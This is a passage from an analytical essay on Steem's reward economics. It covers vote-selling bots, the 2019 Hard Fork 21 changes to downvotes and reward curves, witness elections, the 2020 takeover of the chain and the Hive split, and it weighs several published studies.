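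The league's figures give an idea of the profit. In the last full week before the August 2019 rule change, the top 20 of its 100 highest earners averaged 3.57 SP in curation rewards for every 1,000 SP they held, and the bottom 20 of those 100 averaged 1.18 SP. Without reinvestment, those rates come to about 19% and 6% a year. Curators joined the league voluntarily, so they may not be typical, and the figures do not separate front-running from skill or ordinary autovoting.

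Three weeks after the change, the top group was earning less than before, even though curators now received half of every payout instead of a quarter. The bottom group was earning 56% more. Abh12345 attributed this largely to downvotes on promoted posts, which left front-runners with a share of very small payouts. The top group's decline is evidence that much of its earlier advantage had depended on bid bots, because an advantage from better judgment about posts should have lasted after the bots declined.

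### What posting bots wrote

A posting bot publishes posts or comments automatically. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques*, tried to identify these bots from their writing and behavior. They used data from February to December 2019 and considered only accounts with at least 40 posts or replies.

Two people labeled 984 accounts by hand, 325 as bots and 659 as humans. They first worked separately and disagreed on about 4% of the accounts, mostly ones that seemed to mix automatic and human writing. They then agreed to count an account as a bot if it published at least ten texts in a row from a fixed template, with only details such as numbers, links and account names changing.

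Many of the bots that met this rule were doing routine work. Some notified authors which account had voted for them and how strong the vote was. Others published ranking tables, or announced the winners and stakes of gambling games. The labelers also counted as bots the accounts that copied news or shuffled short sentences into random order, which look more like attempts to earn rewards with no effort. They made an exception for people who posted their workouts through a fitness app, whom they labeled human.

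Kim and colleagues described each account with 33 measurements, nine of which concerned how repetitive its writing was. The method lists the words that recur across an account's posts, then measures each post's distance from that list. If a bot always uses the same five words and adds a new number and a new account name, each message has two words that are not on the list, so the distance is always √2. The distances for a person's posts vary much more. The method groups the distances and examines the group closest to the list, so it can detect a template even if the account also writes other things.

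Another twelve measurements, such as response times and vocabulary, came from earlier studies of Facebook and Twitter bots. The last twelve mostly described payments. Kim and colleagues trained several standard classifiers on four fifths of the accounts and tested them on the rest, rotating the groups until every account had been tested.

The best classifier labeled 93% of accounts correctly, compared with 67% for calling every account human. Using only the nine measures of repetition gave about 90% accuracy. The published precision and recall fit the 93% figure only if the two labels were swapped. In that case, the classifier missed about one bot in seven and mistook about 3 or 4% of humans for bots.

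Most bots on Steemit followed hardly anyone, whereas bots on Twitter often follow many people to gain followers in return. Of the 39 accounts that had sent payments to more than 200 others, 36 were bots, apparently used to run games or manage tokens.

The 93% is less impressive than it sounds because the labels and the main measurements both depend on repeated text, so the classifier learned to reproduce a rule about templates. A bot that varied its wording could have fooled the labelers, and the study would then have scored a classifier's correct detection as an error. Kim and colleagues point out that the labels did not depend entirely on repetition. This is true of the news copiers, but most of the evidence concerns bots that were easy to recognize.

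Kim and colleagues argue that posting bots collect rewards and so discourage people from creating good content, but they did not measure either effect. They considered only accounts that published a lot, so their results do not show that a third of Steemit's accounts were bots.

A few accounts still publish at a rate that would be hard to keep up by hand. The *Steem Blockchain 24-Hour Report* (2026) for 18 August lists 6,043 new posts and comments. One account published 799 of them, an average of one every 108 seconds. The list does not show what they contained.

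### More activity or better content

Delkhosh and colleagues analyzed two separate datasets with two statistical methods and found that more bot engagement on Steemit went with more human engagement. They measured how busy the site was, and bots can make a site busier without making its content more worth reading.

The first method, panel vector autoregression, follows many units over time and predicts each quantity from the recent values of all the quantities. It can detect whether human activity tends to rise after bot activity does, beyond what past human activity would predict. This is better than comparing totals, but it can't rule out a common cause. For example, a well-known author's new post may attract autovotes within minutes and human readers an hour later, without the autovotes having drawn the readers.

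The link may have weakened as a post gathered votes because a bot's vote can make an obscure post more visible but does little for one already on the front page. Curation rewards could produce the same pattern, because a curator gains most by voting before a post becomes popular.

The second method, regression discontinuity in time, compares behavior just before and after a change with a known date. If activity jumps at that date and nothing else happened then, the change probably caused the jump. Delkhosh and colleagues found that changes in financial rewards significantly shifted the behavior of both people and bots. This is stronger evidence of causation than the link between bots and human engagement, but it also concerns how much people did, not how good their posts were.

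Bots can increase engagement where nobody is paid to vote. *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), from INFORMS, an association of operations researchers, describes a study of the Chinese site Weibo. When a comment bot built on a language model replied to people's posts, other users became more likely to engage with those posts, but people did not post more overall. Some of the effect on Steemit could therefore have come from people joining in because a post looked lively. The Weibo study also measured only activity.

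Thelwall came closer to studying content by asking which kinds of post earned money. The study covered 58,054 first posts, all in English. The abstract gives the number as 925,092, but the methods and results show that this was the number of later posts. Thelwall compared payouts instead of vote counts, partly because large-scale automated voting had already made the counts misleading.

Most posts earned nothing, whether or not they were the author's first. First posts earned an average of 1.22 cents and 82% got zero, while later posts averaged 2.01 cents and 78% got zero. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very large payouts.

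Thelwall looked for words that were more common in posts earning at least 10 cents. Among first posts, 44% of the better-paid group mentioned Steemit by name, compared with 20% of the rest. Words such as "my", "name" and "myself" were also more common in the better-paid group. First posts with the phrase "follow me" earned 3.04 cents on average. Recipes, sports news and reports on cryptocurrency prices did badly. A curation bot could have used such words to pick posts likely to earn more, without understanding them.

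Among later posts, the words associated with higher pay were mostly common ones like "so", "if" and "but", probably because longer posts earned more and contained more of these words. Length may also explain why posts that expressed both strong positive and strong negative feelings did well, since a long post has more room for both.

These results support Thelwall's conclusion about sociability as a description of what Steemit paid for. But a payout depends on who voted and how much stake they had, so it is not an independent measure of quality. A careful news report could earn nothing because no large holder saw it.

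The same word lists show what some early posting bots earned. Posts from the Fully Automated Steem Lottery typically made well under a fifth of a cent, and an account that published automated Bitcoin news was also among the strongest markers of low pay. This suggests that crude automation earned little by itself. But Thelwall was looking for words that marked unsuccessful posts, so a bot that earned well would not have appeared on that list. The data also end in July 2017, only weeks after the first bid bot appeared, so few owners of posting bots could have been buying votes for their bots' posts by then.

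## Downvotes and the 2019 rule change

The downvote was the only tool Steem gave its users against self-votes, sold votes and automated junk. Until August 2019, though, users gave up income when they downvoted.

### What a downvote cost

Downvotes drew on the same voting power as upvotes. An account with 1% of the voting stake could collect 538 STEEM a day by voting only for itself, while an honest curator with the same stake earned 135. To cancel the difference of 403 STEEM a day, another account of that size had to use three quarters of its votes. It gave up about 101 STEEM a day if it would otherwise have curated honestly, or 403 if it would otherwise have voted for itself.

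The blockchain paid users nothing for downvoting. The STEEM that a downvote canceled went back to the reward pool, which, as Trafalgar had complained, mostly paid other people who were gaming the rewards.

Downvotes were also public, so the target could see who had cast them and retaliate. A large holder could cancel the rewards on all of a critic's posts and lower the critic's reputation score. Steem Basic Income (SBI), a program that gave its members regular votes in return for a payment, called this the social cost of downvoting. One commenter on SBI's post, a member for over a year, had cast about five downvotes and was scared of the backlash.

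In *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) counted the downvotes cast on Steemit from April 2016 to March 2020. About 46% of downvoters cast a single downvote and 83% cast no more than ten, while 3.55% cast more than a hundred. Sun and colleagues call this last group active downvoters and classify about 14% of them as suspected bots.

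They identified the bots by name alone. An account counted as a suspected bot if its name was a word followed by a number, such as "cheetah01", and accounts that shared the word counted as one owner's Sybil group. Some of these groups followed a leader and downvoted the same posts. The rule misses bots with other kinds of names and wrongly includes people whose usernames are a word and a number. It also can't distinguish bots that attack their owner's enemies from bots that police spam, so the paper's recommendation that Steemit consider banning bots from voting goes further than the evidence supports.

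Roughly 9% of downvotes passed between two users who had each downvoted the other, and Sun and colleagues suggest that these may have been retaliatory. The share was about 22% in the first few quarters, when there were few downvotes. Some of the 9% probably wasn't retaliation, since two people can simply dislike each other's posts. But the measure also misses people who retaliated from a second account or had friends do it, as well as downvotes that people never cast because they expected retaliation. That deterrence may have done most of the damage.

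### The new rules

Trafalgar and Kevin Wong proposed changing three rules together in a package that users called the Economic Improvement Proposal. *HF21 and the Steem Vision* reports that only two of the top witnesses, including its writer, voted against the package in an unofficial poll. The changes took effect with Hard Fork 21 on 27 August 2019.

The first change raised the curators' share of payouts from 25% to 50%. This reduced the ratio of self-voting payouts to average honest-voting payouts from four to two.

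The second change gave every account a separate budget for downvotes, equal to 25% of its ordinary voting power. According to Jga (2019), in *Complete guide to understand rewards in HF21*, an account uses this budget first and draws on its ordinary voting power only when the budget is empty. It can cast a full-strength downvote every 9.6 hours without giving up any upvotes, or let the budget fill for five days and cast about twelve in a row.

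The third replaced the linear reward curve with a convergent linear one, which pays small posts less per rshare than large ones. Vandeberg introduced the idea with the formula n² / (n + 1), where n is the number of rshares on a post. Vandeberg's worked example uses n² / (n/5 + 1), which takes longer to become nearly linear. In it, Bob's post with 5 rshares has a claim of 12.5, Alice's with 10 has 33.3, and Charlie's with 20 has 80. Doubling the rshares multiplies the claim by 2.67 from Bob to Alice but by only 2.4 from Alice to Charlie, because the curve gets closer to linear as rshares increase.

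The developers put a different formula into the code. *Steem Rewards Formulas Deep-dive* gives it as:

claim = ((r + s)² − s²) / (r + 4s)

Here r is the number of rshares on the post and s is a constant, 2 trillion. The numerator expands to r × (r + 2s), so a post keeps the fraction (r + 2s) / (r + 4s) of the claim it would have had under the linear curve. That fraction rises from about 2s / 4s, or one half, when r is tiny to nearly 1 when r is huge. Small posts therefore keep much more of their claim than they would under n² / (n + 1), which gives a post with almost no rshares almost no claim.

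The *Deep-dive* works out what one full-strength vote would be worth on a post with no other votes, at a later STEEM price of about $0.26:

| SP behind the vote | Rshares added | Linear value | Value under the new curve | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,874 | 0.2 trillion | $0.073 | $0.037 | 51% |
| 58,742 | 2 trillion | $0.726 | $0.436 | 60% |
| 587,423 | 20 trillion | $7.261 | $6.224 | 86% |

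The curve applies to a post's total votes, so ten small votes earn a post as much as one large vote of the same total weight. A small vote is also worth up to twice as much on a popular post as on one that nobody else has voted for.

A post that keeps half of its linear claim loses a little less than half of its payout. The pool still pays out in full, so when total claims shrink, each remaining claim is worth more STEEM. Jga ran recent votes through the new formula and estimated that claims would average 0.9 per rshare. On that estimate, the smallest posts would get about 56% of their previous payout, and the largest would gain about 11%. Steemit told users that posts worth more than 20 STEEM would gain and the rest would lose, but by Jga's estimate the dividing line was closer to 40 STEEM.

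### How the three were meant to work together

Trafalgar's case in *EIP FAQ* rests on a calculation that, for simplicity, uses the same pool as before. Under the new split, the self-voter with 1% of the voting stake still makes 538 STEEM a day, while an honest curator of the same size makes 269. One equal-sized account can use its free downvotes to cancel a quarter of the self-voter's rewards, or 134.5 STEEM. Two such accounts cancel 269, leaving the self-voter with the same amount as the honest curator. If the downvotes against them go slightly beyond that, self-voters earn less than they would from honest curation, and because the downvotes are free, they can't expect their opponents to give up.

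But two downvoters for every self-voter is a lot if, as Trafalgar believed, three quarters of the active stake was gaming the rewards. Among 100 equal accounts, 25 honest ones could discipline only 12 of the other 75. Trafalgar expected the rest to follow in a cascade. Self-voters who had to stop would resent the ones still doing it, turn their own free downvotes on them, and free up the downvotes that had been aimed at the converts. If everyone behaved that way, the 25 would become 37, then 55, then 82, who could easily discipline the last 18. But if the converts only curate and never downvote, the original 25 can still discipline only 12.

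The new curve was meant to stop self-voters from hiding. Suppose the 1% account's votes are worth 538 STEEM a day before the curve applies. By jga's conversion, the account would keep about 491 STEEM if it voted for ten large posts of its own, where everyone could see them. If it scattered the same votes over 1,000 comments, it would keep about 281, barely more than the 269 an honest curator could make on popular posts, and the owner would still have to produce the comments. Scatt

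ering votes this way instead of voting for ten posts reduced earnings by about 43% under the new curve, compared with 99% under the squared curve, but the smaller reduction was still roughly enough to discourage hiding.

Jga compares the curve to a taxi's basic fare, because a post with a large payout earns about 5.7 STEEM less than it would under a linear curve. An owner who spreads the same stake over more posts therefore loses that amount more often. The rule affected bid-bot customers in the same way, and jga calculated that one purchase of 700 STEEM would return 34 STEEM more than seven purchases of 100 STEEM for different posts.

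The new split also exposed more of vote-sellers' income to downvotes, which the proposal's supporters did not spell out. Under the old split, a seller whose buyers broke even got 75% of a vote's value from the buyer in advance and 25% as a curation reward a week later. A downvote could reduce only the curation reward. Under the new split, each part was 50%, so downvotes could reduce twice as much of the seller's income.

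Evidence from another blockchain suggested that a larger share for curators would not stop vote-buying by itself. A commenter under *EIP FAQ* reported that people still bought votes on Golos, a site that had copied Steem's software, even though authors there could give curators between 51% and 90% of the payout. The commenter blamed a kind of addiction to the trending page. Trafalgar replied that Golos had kept linear rewards and downvotes that used as much voting power as upvotes, so its failure was no surprise.

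### What people expected

Smartsteem told its customers that author rewards would fall by 43%. Most of that comes from the split, and the rest from another change on the same day, which cut the pool's share of new STEEM from 75% to 65% to pay for a development fund. Together, the two changes lowered authors' share of all new STEEM from 56.25% to 32.5%.

Trafalgar answered that honest authors had been getting 75% of very little. If holders stopped voting for themselves, authors would share a much larger amount, and "50% of a pumpkin is more than 75% of a grape." By the figures above, votes for honest authors would have to grow by about 73% before those authors broke even. If a quarter of the stake had been voting honestly, that share would have to reach about 43%.

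Authors of small posts had more to fear, since the curve cut their rewards too. With the same votes, a very small post would earn only about a third of what it had before. Exyle (2019), in *All the different reward curves explained in an easy to understand way*, worried about what the witness called Steem's middle class, people who had slowly built up enough SP for their votes to matter and whose votes would now shrink. Exyle also doubted that large holders would use their new advantage to do "the right thing". A commenter on the post with about 6,000 SP threatened to vote only for trending posts if the curve stayed steep for too long. Some of this alarm came from drawings of a curve that started at zero. Another commenter pointed out that the coded version was milder.

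*A serious attempt at repairing the STEEM Economic Improvement Proposal* objected that the curve penalized splitting only when the resulting payouts were small. A holder with a large stake could still divide it among a hundred fairly large accounts and lose little. The post proposed a curve that rose by a fixed percentage, such as 5%, for each tenfold increase in size, so that splitting a stake a hundred ways would lose the holder about 9% at every level. A supporter of the official proposal replied that this missed the aim, which was only to stop people from hiding in tiny payouts that were impractical to hunt down. The supporter argued that large self-votes were already visible and that downvotes could handle them.

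People disagreed most about the bots. In a comment under its own post, SBI said that bots controlled less than 15% of the reward pool and that their share would pass 20%, and probably approach 30%, within a year. It reasoned that small posts would now need extra votes to reach the better-paid part of the curve, and that buying votes was the surest way to get there. SBI had an interest in this conclusion, since it went on to tell readers they would need its votes more than ever. Its starting figure is also well below the quarter to a third that the best counts from 2018 support.

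*A serious attempt* reached a similar view by applying the new split and versions of the new curve to several weeks of old transactions. Bot owners gained, their customers lost, and commenting paid less. A critic called the method "garbage-in garbage-out" because the change was meant to make people behave differently. The critic was right that such a test can't forecast anyone's share a year later. But it does show who would lose if nobody changed their behavior, and it took no subtle prediction to see that small commenters would lose.

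Others expected the rule change to hurt the bots. The user gandhibaba thought they would become less attractive and harder to use. *HF21 looks likely to pass through* predicted that the curve would do little and that free downvotes would help users police vote-trading circles and stolen content. OCDB was a bot that sold votes at a guaranteed profit to authors its curators had approved. Its operators expected downvotes on many posts with bought votes, "especially those with no moderation behind them". The bot had collected over 4.3 million SP from lenders in under a year, and its operators hoped to draw more away from competitors.

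SBI also worried that if anonymous downvotes were cheap enough, a seller of upvotes could buy them to use against authors, who would then need more upvotes to make up the loss. Smartsteem promised not to sell downvotes.

### What happened next

Downvoting rose within days. Abh12345 (2019), in *Tumbleweed for Sale*, added up the SP behind each day's downvotes, counting a half-strength downvote from an account with 1,000 SP as 500. The total averaged 32 million SP a day from 1 to 26 August and 109 million from 3 to 6 September. The number of downvotes rose by only about half, from roughly 2,900 a day to 4,300, so the average downvote had more than twice as much stake behind it. Most of the increase therefore came from larger holders or people voting at greater strength.

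Downvoting was still a small part of all voting. Lostmine27's figures for late 2018 imply that about 117 million SP belonged to accounts that voted. At ten full votes a day, that stake could cast 1,170 million SP in upvotes. The downvotes of early September amounted to about 9% of that capacity and used a little over a third of the free downvote budget. Spread evenly over the three quarters of stake that Trafalgar suspected, they would have canceled about an eighth of its rewards, but his argument called for half. If downvotes changed people's behavior, they did so by canceling a large share of selected targets' rewards or by frightening everyone else.

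Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, used regression discontinuity in time to study the change. After the change, bots cast significantly fewer upvotes and users sent them significantly fewer payments, but users did not significantly change how much voting power they delegated to bots. People also cast fewer upvotes and published fewer posts and comments, and more of them downvoted each other.

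Abh12345's chart of STEEM payments to some of the more popular bots shows the same decline in buying. In *Are delegations to bid-bots falling since the recent hard fork?*, he also found that eleven bots held almost 23.6 million SP of borrowed stake on 6 August and about 19.8 million three weeks after the fork. He gives the fall as 19%, but it is 16% of the starting figure.

The two findings can both be right. Abh12345 followed eleven large bots and measured the amount of SP, while Li and colleagues' method looks for a clear jump on the day of the fork, which a gradual withdrawal over several weeks may not produce. Although the bots lost many of their customers, they kept most of their lenders, and on either account most of the stake stayed where it was.

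Delegation had also stopped being a good measure of vote-selling, because some bots now used the borrowed SP for other things. @ocdb and @buildawhale used their free downvotes on accounts that abh12345 considered some of the worst offenders. One commenter claimed that many bots had switched to automated voting for curation rewards, made as much as 1,000 STEEM a day, and passed none of it on to their lenders. Because curators got half of every payout, a program that voted early on popular posts could earn well without selling votes.

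Smartsteem stopped auctioning votes and sold them instantly instead. It also began curating manually, giving priority to people who had lent it at least 500 SP, a step toward the delegation bots that later replaced the auctions. The operator of @buildawhale stopped selling its votes and told a sympathetic user that the site had been doomed on its old path. OCDB kept selling votes but raised its minimum bid, because a small purchase on an unpopular post was no longer profitable. It also warned authors that it would judge their posts more harshly.

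How ordinary authors fared is harder to tell. *Have My Assumptions About HF21 Been Validated?*, by a witness who had campaigned for such changes for years, answered its own question with a fairly confident yes a few weeks after the fork. It gives before-and-after earnings for three authors:

| Author | Average payout before | Average payout after | Change in the author's own share |
|---|---|---|---|
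| @freebornangel | $3.73 | $4.89 | −$0.35 |
| @old-guy-photos | $4.10 | $6.92 | +$0.38 |
| @nonameslefttouse | $6.31 | $36.46 | +$13.50 |

All three posts earned more in total, but after the curators took their half, one author was worse off, one was slightly better off, and one had done extremely well. The witness described the choice as random but picked all three from people they had known, followed or voted for, so the results for these established authors are weak evidence about newcomers. @freebornangel replied that their vote was worth much less and that nobody voted on comments any more. Another user complained that a vote for a great post with little support was now worth less than the same vote for a popular author. They said more and more people were therefore setting up automatic votes for authors who were sure to reach the linear part of the curve. A third user, a curator, was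 more than happy with the new rewards but found their feed quiet because many of the talented authors they followed had left long before.

Downvoting also led to the retaliation people had feared. A commenter under *Tumbleweed for Sale* had downvoted a trending post that had only one game screenshot and $40 in pending rewards, and the post's author responded with three downvotes. Li and colleagues' finding on reciprocal downvoting suggests that this was not an isolated case. But reciprocal downvotes would rise with downvoting overall, so the increase does not necessarily mean that people had become more vindictive.

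### Why no single rule can take the credit

Li and colleagues attribute the effects they measured to the downvote budget. Their method links a sudden change to whatever happened on the date it occurred, so it cannot separate the downvote budget's effects from those of the other changes on 27 August 2019. That day, the curators' share doubled, the reward curve changed, the reward pool shrank, and the window for the early-vote penalty fell from 15 minutes to 5. A bug also appeared that afternoon, and according to *The Steem News @ 27 August 2019* (2019), the blockchain was not running smoothly again until just before 7 p.m. UTC, four hours after the fork.

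Bot operators had other reasons to change. Three days earlier, *The Steem News @ 24 August 2019* (2019) reported that one leading witness had threatened an aggressive campaign against any bot that kept promoting poor posts, and against its lenders. Yabapmatt, who owned Steem Bot Tracker, joined in and said that every service listed there should use its votes responsibly. His opinion mattered because buyers found the bots through that site. An operator who closed an auction that week might have been responding to the new rules, the threats, or both.

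Several of the results have more than one plausible explanation. For example, if buyers break even, they pay bots what a vote will earn them as authors, and the new split and the smaller pool cut those earnings by 42%. STEEM payments to bots would then have fallen by 42% even if authors had bought the same votes and nobody had cast a free downvote. The fall in bots' own upvotes is better evidence that vote-selling declined, but lower profits, fear of downvotes and the witnesses' campaign could each have caused that fall.

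The same goes for the fall in posts and comments. Li and colleagues attribute it to people hesitating because of more negative feedback. But authors had also just taken a large pay cut, which was largest for the smallest posts and comments, and that would discourage writing too. Only the increase in downvoting can be traced fairly clearly to one rule, because nothing else in the package reduced what users gave up by downvoting, though the campaign against bad posts also encouraged them to do it.

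Other sites have changed one thing at a time. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, stopped penalizing users for downvoting questions, and *Effects of Peer Penalty on Online Community Participation* (Yang, 2020) used that change to isolate the effect of being downvoted. People whose questions received downvotes were less likely to ask or answer again, but those who did wrote longer posts, which Yang reads as a sign of more effort. This supports Li and colleagues' explanation for the lost posts on Steemit. But *Fewer Reviews but Better Content*, by Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai, found that people wrote fewer but higher-quality reviews after a restaurant review site abolished downvotes. Neither site paid its members in cryptocurrency for votes, so these results don't settle what happened on Steemit.

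Before the fork, Trafalgar had explained why the three changes should not be made one at a time. Each measure does more harm the further it goes. A very high curation share leaves too little for authors, a very large downvote budget encourages gangs to cancel other people's rewards for profit, and a steep curve brings back the piling-on of Steemit's first year. Three moderate changes might achieve as much as one extreme change with less damage, and Steemit agreed that all three had to be introduced together. The argument was sensible, but introducing them together left no period in which users had free downvotes and the old split, or the new split and the old curve. Comparing small posts with large ones could isolate part of the curve's effect, since the curve barely touched the largest posts. No similar comparison is available for the split and the downvote budget, which reached every account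 on the same afternoon.

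## Who controlled the rules

The August 2019 changes needed approval from 17 of Steem's 21 witnesses. SP holders elect the witnesses, and owners who lend their SP to a bot can still use its full weight in that election. Owners could therefore earn rent from vote-selling while using the same stake to help elect the only people able to change the rules that made vote-selling profitable.

### How the elections work

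An account can vote for up to 30 witnesses, and each vote carries the account's entire stake. The 20 candidates backed by the most stake win seats, and the last seat rotates among the runners-up. Instead of voting itself, an account can name a proxy, which then votes with the stake of both. Proxies can also name proxies, and *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023) explains that the last proxy in the series votes with the combined stake of every account in it.

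Because voters don't have to divide their stake among candidates, a well-organized minority can win every elected seat. Suppose one holder has 40% of the stake and votes for 20 candidates. The other 60% belongs to three equal groups, each with its own list of 20. Each of the holder's candidates gets votes from 40% of the stake and each of the others gets 20%, so the holder's candidates win all 20 seats. If the three groups agreed on a single list, their candidates would win all 20.

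*How Hard is Takeover* contrasts this with TRON, another blockchain, where voters must divide their stake among the candidates they choose. Under that rule, the holder with 40% could be sure of about eight of the 20 seats by backing only eight candidates. A rule change on Steem needs 17 approvals and five refusals are enough to stop it, so eight witnesses could block any change but could not pass one.

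### A few large electors

Few users took part in electing witnesses. In August 2018 users cast more than 21 million votes on posts, but only a few thousand users a month set or changed their votes for witnesses. Li and Palanisamy also found that the winners rarely changed. In the first eight months of 2018, a group of 18 witnesses held 17 of the 21 seats.

Voting weight was also concentrated, though the low turnover could mean that voters were happy with their witnesses. At the end of August 2018, the strongest elector voted with $19.8 million worth of stake, or about 7.9 million SP. The stake belonged to another user, who had named that account as a proxy. The second strongest elector, with $12.1 million, was the account of the exchange that most Steemit users traded on. Of the 20 witnesses who had produced the most blocks, 19 had votes from at least two of the three strongest electors.

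The user behind the strongest elector also supplied the most stake to suspected bots. (Li and Palanisamy write "top-1 witness" here, but the passage they refer back to describes the elector.) The exchange was probably @blocktrades, the other large lender to bid bots. If so, the two most powerful voters in witness elections both drew on stake whose owners were renting out votes.

This gave the lenders a chance to protect vote-selling, but it doesn't show that they took it. Li and Palanisamy did not check whether witnesses who depended on these electors were more tolerant of bots. Only two of the top witnesses had opposed the 2019 package in the unofficial poll, which is also evidence against a simple story of capture. But the package came more than two years after the linear curve made self-votes and sold votes so profitable, and some witnesses, including jerrybanfield, had run bid bots themselves.

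A powerful voter may also back witnesses who would have won anyway. Li, Xu and Duan (2023) accounted for this in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains* by recalculating each election without a given voter and counting how many seats changed hands. (DPoS, or delegated proof of stake, is this system of elected block producers.) Their analysis covered the blockchains Steem, TRON and EOSIO from August 2018 to July 2020. Until February 2020, no single voter on any of the three decided more than about 20% of the seats.

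On Steem that is about four seats, which gave one account a lot of influence but left it one seat short of the number needed to block a rule change.

The same study found that only about half of all STEEM was locked as SP. Anyone who could acquire the rest and lock it could overturn an election. The one-half figure overstates participation because it includes SP whose owners never voted for a witness.

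### The takeover of 2020

Steemit, Inc. had held the largest stake on Steem, about 20% of all STEEM, since the chain's earliest days. It had promised not to vote with that stake, and for years it had not used it in these elections. In February 2020 Justin Sun, the founder of TRON, who had made no such promise, bought the company and the stake.

The witnesses responded with new software that stopped five accounts, including @steemit, from moving their coins or voting for witnesses. On 2 March, newcomers replaced all 20 elected witnesses within an hour and then lifted the restrictions.

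Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0*, traced this to nine accounts that took part in that day's election after at least a year's absence. Eight of them used the same proxy and backed the same list. They included three of the restricted accounts and the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex. The restricted accounts could not vote until the new witnesses released them, so stake from outside the company must have decided the first round.

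Much of that stake belonged to the exchanges' customers. Steem's designers had relied on voters having their own money at risk, but when an exchange votes with its customers' coins, the customers bear most of the risk. Delegation had already let people vote on posts with stake they didn't own, and here votes cast with other people's stake decided who ran the blockchain. Binance and Huobi withdrew from the election almost at once, while Poloniex stayed for about two and a half months.

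Other large holders then backed the old witnesses, who at one point won back half of the elected seats, but neither side could reliably reach 17. On 20 March the old witnesses and much of the community left for Hive, a copy of the Steem blockchain. Hive copied existing balances but left out the stake that Sun had bought from Steemit and some accounts that had supported his witnesses. *Hive Hardfork 24* lists correcting mistaken exclusions among the aims of a later upgrade.

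By Li, Xu and Duan's measure, a single voter decided nearly every seat on Steem for months after the takeover. The share of STEEM locked as SP rose from about 50% to 65% in March, which suggests that the contest led holders to lock up about another 15% of the supply.

*Blockchain Takeovers* credits each witness's blocks to the voters who elected that witness, in proportion to their stake, then finds the smallest number of voters who together account for more than half of the blocks. That number fell from 49 to 2 around 2 March and recovered to 14 as other holders fought back. After the split, it was 5 on Steem and 29 on Hive, and the gap was still large a year later.

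The paper also measures how evenly influence is spread among the largest voters active on a given day, adjusted for the number of these voters. By this measure, the two chains returned to similar levels within about five months. Five equal voters would score as well as fifty, so the count is the better guide to how few people could control the chain.

### Two chains with one history

Hive began with almost the same code as Steem, the same reward rules and a copy of every old post, but different people were in charge. Of the 27 witnesses who had produced the most blocks over Hive's whole history, including the part it shares with Steem, only two stopped producing blocks after the takeover. On Steem, 20 new witnesses took over, only one of whom had produced a block before.

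Ba (2023) counted users' operations on each chain up to January 2021. Social operations include follows, votes and comments, while financial ones include transfers and savings. The last column is calculated from Ba's totals.

| Chain and period | Social operations | Financial operations | Social per financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steem before the split | 914.8 million | 62.1 million | 15 |
| Steem after the split | 78.8 million | 10.3 million | 8 |
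| Hive after the split | 206.2 million | 4.0 million | 51 |

Most of the voting and commenting moved to Hive, while most of the transfers stayed on Steem. This fits the idea that bloggers left and traders stayed, but the counts include votes cast by autovoters, so Hive's higher total of votes and comments doesn't mean more people were reading.

On Steem, the departures increased the new owner's influence. *Last Thoughts & Stats* (2020), by a user who was withdrawing their last SP, listed the accounts that the writer attributed to Sun and Steemit. These accounts' share of all SP rose from 42% on 29 May to 47.1% on 18 June, but only because other people were leaving. Total SP fell from 164.8 million to 145.3 million, while the listed accounts' holdings fell slightly from about 69 million. The writer expected Steemit to control the chain's development fund as well, since no proposal could win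 funding against that much stake.

Hive's witnesses began changing their rules. According to Hive's roadmap, the new chain launched with a 30-day delay before newly locked stake counts in witness elections. On Steem, such a delay would have given the old witnesses a month's warning of the exchanges' votes. It would not have stopped Steemit from voting with its own stake, which it had locked long before. Since June 2021, votes for witnesses have also expired after a year of inactivity.

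The June 2021 upgrade also changed curation. Until then, curators still had a reason to vote before everyone else, as soon as the five-minute penalty ended. *Curation: Now and to come*, written by a Hive user shortly before the change, explains that everyone who voted in a post's first 24 hours would earn at the same rate. Votes over the next two days would form a second group, within which voting earlier would also bring no advantage.

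This removed most of the profit from front-running. If the front-runner and the bid bot earn at the same rate, the front-runner in the earlier example gets 0.10 STEEM instead of 1. Voting automatically still saves people from having to read posts, but it no longer earns more than reading the post and voting that evening.

Hive's next major change to voting came in November 2025, when an upgrade let accounts cast about ten votes a day without each one weakening the next. The roadmap's plans for 2026 cover smart contracts, programming tools and running the blockchain on phones, and none is aimed at vote-selling.

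### Delegation bots on Steem

On Steem, vote-selling survived in a different form, through delegation bots. By Palmer's count, these bots owned 4.54% of all SP in December 2024 and controlled 37.37%, including SP that others had lent them. The share they controlled rose to 37.6% by February 2025 because other holders were withdrawing, as had happened with Sun's share in 2020. The amount they controlled stayed at about 115 billion VESTS.

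In a later comment, Palmer put the share the bots controlled at about 42%, again with about 115 billion VESTS. If both numbers are right, total SP had shrunk by about a tenth. Or Palmer may have counted the bots' own stake twice, since adding that 4.5% to the earlier 37.6% also gives about 42%. Palmer wrote in the same discussion that the numbers looked similar to earlier ones, so the 42% is poor evidence that the bots were growing. *Steem Account Distribution*, an undated follow-up, puts the share the bots controlled about 1% lower than in the first count, and the share they owned about 2% higher.

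It also shows that delegation concentrates voting power over posts. Thirty-four accounts owned more than about 605,000 SP each. After delegation, 45 accounts controlled more than that amount, and together they controlled almost half of all SP.

Downvotes could have made this business unprofitable, and the rules still gave users a free allowance. In *Programming Diary #31* (2024), Palmer describes supporting a small new campaign against abuse by letting a program use "my two downvotes per day" to copy a trusted account's downvotes. Palmer had argued against downvotes in 2017 but now thought the existing reward system needed some.

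Most people had stopped using downvotes. The developer of Thoth, a Steem curation project, wrote in a comment in the thread *RE: Programming Diary #40* that the delegation bots "only really took off after the downvotes stopped". A delegation bot rewards its lenders with votes, so its business depends on nobody canceling those votes with downvotes.

One reader of Palmer's figures feared that a 50% share would be irreversible. Palmer doubted that any share was, though a higher one would be harder to recover from. Palmer also thought a few of the largest investors could still reverse the situation if they chose to. The reader accepted that owners could take back their SP but asked why anyone would choose to earn less for more effort.

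STEEM now trades far below its 2018 price. Rich (2026), in *Steem (STEEM) Price Reaches $0.0469 on Top Exchanges*, puts the value of all STEEM at $24.47 million on 9 September 2026. In August 2018, the two strongest electors alone voted with stake worth $31.9 million.

### Rules or participants

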